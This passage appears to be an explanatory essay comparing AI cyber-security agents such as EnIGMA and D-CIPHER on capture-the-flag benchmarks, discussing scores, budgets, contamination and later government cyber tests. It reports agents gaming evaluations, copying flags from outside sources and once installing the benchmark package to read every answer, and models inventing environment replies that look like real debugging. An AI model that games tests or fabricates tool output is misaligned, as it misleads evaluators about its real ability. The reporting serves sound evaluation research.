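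A rerun of NYU's older agent shows how much a better model can do by itself. Udeshi and colleagues gave that agent the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it solved 26 of the 200 NYU challenges, one fewer than EnIGMA, and 19 of 50 on HackTheBox, against EnIGMA's 13. They copied EnIGMA's scores from its paper, which came out a month before this version of Claude, so the older agent probably had the stronger model.

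EnIGMA+, the modified version that Amazon researchers built, allows a closer comparison. With the October version of Claude it solved 16.7% of 192 NYU challenges, according to Zhuo and colleagues, compared with 13.0% for the older agent. The gap of 3.7 percentage points is only a rough estimate of how much EnIGMA's whole interface helped this model, because the two teams used different limits and slightly different sets of challenges. The debugger and server connection can account for only part of the gap.

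### An agent without interactive tools

Turtayev and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, got strong results without interactive tools. They let their agent run ordinary commands in Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work, but not text editors or interactive programs. It solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote down its reasoning before each command. A stronger reasoning model, o1-preview, wrote a plan once per attempt, before the twelfth turn. The agent had five attempts per task, each starting afresh and lasting up to 30 turns.

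Palisade excluded 15 of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two required the model to look at images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. Counting all 15 as failures still gives 81 out of 100, nine more than EnIGMA.

Repeated attempts give a larger advantage than the exclusions. With Palisade's simplest agent, going from one attempt to ten raised GPT-4o's score from 26 tasks to 43, and GPT-4's from 40 to 53. The stronger planner mattered much less. The final agent solved 79 tasks when GPT-4o wrote the plan and 78 with no plan. Its score fell further, to 73, without a feature that forces the model's replies into a fixed format so that the software can reliably read its commands and flags.

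With a newer model, EnIGMA's interface also scored close to Palisade's agent. In EnIGMA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 78 of 91 InterCode-CTF tasks (85.7%) on a measure that allows one attempt. When both kinds of agent solve nearly every task, their scores can't tell us much about which has the better tools.

Palisade's result shows that interactive tools were unnecessary at high-school level, including for reverse engineering, where its agent solved 25 of 26 tasks. Palisade did not test harder binary challenges. InterCode-CTF has only four binary exploitation tasks, and Palisade kept one of them.

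Turtayev and colleagues also worried that the models had seen the tasks in training. When they asked the agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. They attributed seven of these to the tasks being easy, since the agent needed only a turn or two. But in one ordinary run, the agent visited a web address from a different task and found that task's flag. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark.

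### D-CIPHER and the harder benchmark

NYU CTF Bench, with its university-level challenges, is a better test of whether the debugger helps. Nine of EnIGMA's ten NYU authors went on to build D-CIPHER, which has no interactive tools and instead divides the work among several agents. An "auto-prompter" explores the challenge and writes the opening prompt, a planner splits the problem into tasks, and an executor carries out each task with a fresh history. The executors can run shell commands, write files, and decompile or disassemble programs with Ghidra.

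D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of the NYU challenges with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with EnIGMA's 13.5%. Converting the percentages that Udeshi and colleagues report for each category into numbers of challenges shows where the difference arose:

| Category | Older NYU agent | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER | D-CIPHER without auto-prompter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography (52) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Reverse engineering (51) | 11 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
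| Binary exploitation (39) | 3 | 7 | 5 | 11 |
| Miscellaneous (24) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Web (19) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Forensics (15) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total (200) | 26 | 27 | 38 | 44 |

EnIGMA solved more challenges than the full D-CIPHER only in binary exploitation, where a solver is most likely to need both a debugger and a server connection. This result is consistent with the interactive tools helping. But D-CIPHER, which has no interactive tools, solved 11 of these challenges when run without its auto-prompter. In reverse engineering, where a debugger is also useful, EnIGMA solved the fewest challenges of all four agents. The counts are small enough that a rerun could easily change which agent solves two or three of the challenges.

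The comparison also favored D-CIPHER because it used the October version of Claude, and because Udeshi and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if the correct flag appeared anywhere in the agents' conversation, even if the planner never submitted it. With GPT-4o, the totals were much closer, at 21 for D-CIPHER and 19 for EnIGMA.

### The same models and budget

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, ran both agents themselves, using the same three models for each and allowing three attempts per challenge, at about $3 per attempt. They tested the agents on 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench and in five live online contests held in 2025. The table shows the share of challenges solved in at least one of the three attempts.

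| Model | NYU: EnIGMA | NYU: D-CIPHER | Live: EnIGMA | Live: D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.4% | 14.4% | 9.7% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.2% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Average | 16.3% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 5.3% |

EnIGMA did better than D-CIPHER this time, though only slightly in the live contests. The percentages imply 176 live challenges, so EnIGMA had 38 solutions across the three models and D-CIPHER had 28. Eight of EnIGMA's ten extra solutions came with GPT-4.1, and the two agents had the same number of solutions when they used Claude. Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat the contests often enough to calculate margins of error.

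Oddly, D-CIPHER did much worse here than in its developers' own test. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 10.6% of the NYU challenges in three attempts, whereas Udeshi and colleagues had reported 19.0%. Their generous scoring may explain some of the gap. Lee and colleagues also had to adapt both agents to their system, and D-CIPHER then had more infrastructure or execution failures, so the adaptation may have hurt its performance more than EnIGMA's.

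*CTFusion* is the fairer comparison of the two agents on models and money, but it still compares whole systems, since D-CIPHER lacks interactive tools and also uses several agents. The interactive tools also did not eliminate the problem they were built for. Lee and colleagues list interactive processes among current agents' weaknesses, and both agents persistently struggled with binary exploitation.

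### Old challenges and new ones

Both agents' solve rates were more than twice as high on the NYU challenges as on the live ones. One possible reason is data contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or their solutions. The NYU challenges date from 2017 to 2023, and contestants publish write-ups of their solutions. All three models have training data from 2024 or later. The live challenges were new when the agents attempted them, so no model could have memorized their solutions.

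The other possible reason is that the live challenges were harder. Lee and colleagues checked this using the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, assigns to each event. The weights suggested broadly similar difficulty, but they apply to whole contests, not individual challenges. Lee and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and don't claim to separate the two causes.

They also tried telling D-CIPHER not to use any "pre-trained knowledge" of the challenge. Its score with GPT-4.1 and Gemini fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, and they attribute much of the difference to remembered solutions. This is weak evidence, because an instruction can't remove what a model has memorized, and a model that followed it literally might also avoid using the general security knowledge it needed.

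Internet access creates a more visible problem: the agent can look up the answers. When Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER, its score on the NYU challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. In one run it installed the benchmark's software package, which contains every flag, and read the answer from it. EnIGMA's prompt also permits the model to use any online resource, so its logs should be checked for cheating too.

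Even a write-up with the flag removed can help a model a good deal. Zhuo and colleagues gave models such write-ups as hints on a separate set of 658 challenges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 36.2% to 46.4%, even though fewer than a quarter of the challenges had a matching write-up.

Contamination makes the absolute scores hard to trust, but it doesn't obviously explain EnIGMA's lead over D-CIPHER. Both agents used the same models, and EnIGMA solved about 1.3 times as many of the old challenges and 1.4 times as many of the new ones.

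### When the model invents the replies

A model that soliloquizes makes up the environment's replies. In a single response, it might write a debugger command, an imagined result, a second command and finally a flag, without the environment running anything.

An imagined session can mislead anyone who reads an agent's log, because it may look like skilled debugging and a search for `debug_start` would count it as use of the tool. The reader has to check which text came from the environment and which from the model. If an imagined session ends with the correct flag, the model may have remembered the solution. A scoring rule like D-CIPHER's, which accepts a flag anywhere in the conversation, would credit the agent with solving the challenge.

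### Training and testing other models

Researchers have also used EnIGMA, mainly through EnIGMA+, as a standard setting for comparing and training models. Zhuo and colleagues report in *Cyber-Zero* that EnIGMA takes one to three days to run more than 300 challenges, while EnIGMA+ takes under five hours. EnIGMA+ runs the challenges in parallel, each in a container with its own network connection.

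EnIGMA+ also stops a run after 40 turns rather than after spending $3. Under a spending limit, an expensive model gets fewer turns than a cheap one, so the score partly reflects prices. A turn limit gives every model the same number of turns, but the score then doesn't reflect how much each turn costs.

With the same interface, models scored between 1.6% (Qwen3-8B, a small open model) and 18.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on NYU CTF Bench. That range is far wider than any gap between EnIGMA and competing agents.

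Training can produce large gains with the same interface. Zhuo and colleagues had two open models attempt the 658 training challenges in CTF-Dojo using EnIGMA+, then trained other models on 486 successful runs. Qwen3-32B's average score across three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%. Their earlier paper, *Cyber-Zero*, simulated the runs without a real environment. One model acted as the contestant, and another, which had the challenge's write-up, generated the computer's replies. Training on 9,464 of these runs raised the same model's average score to 33.4%.

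These gains don't show that the models learned to use the debugger. Models may not use EnIGMA's special tools regularly, and a successful run may contain only ordinary shell commands. Training on such puzzles may also teach a model habits specific to the benchmark. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 papers in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* and concluded that scoring tasks as solved or unsolved can't distinguish real ability from adaptation to the test.

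### Security agents in 2026

The bash-only mini-SWE-agent succeeds at fixing bugs, where most commands run and finish. That success doesn't establish that a model can work on a difficult binary without a persistent debugger.

Security evaluators have extended their tests from single puzzles to whole networks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long series of steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step range in three of ten attempts, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. Evaluators also still use shorter tasks. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once.

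Spending limits deserve more attention in light of these tests. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the cap on computing changes both agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. In *CTFusion*, EnIGMA was more likely than D-CIPHER to use up its $3 budget because it explored so much, so a larger budget might have widened its lead. The Institute also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which suggests that the problem in the NYU logs persists.

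The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) includes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The Institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

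The Institute's abstract describes the network and the disabled safeguards but not the design of the agent's tools. The result shows how much models have improved since EnIGMA solved 27 puzzles, but it isn't evidence for or against an interface like EnIGMA's.
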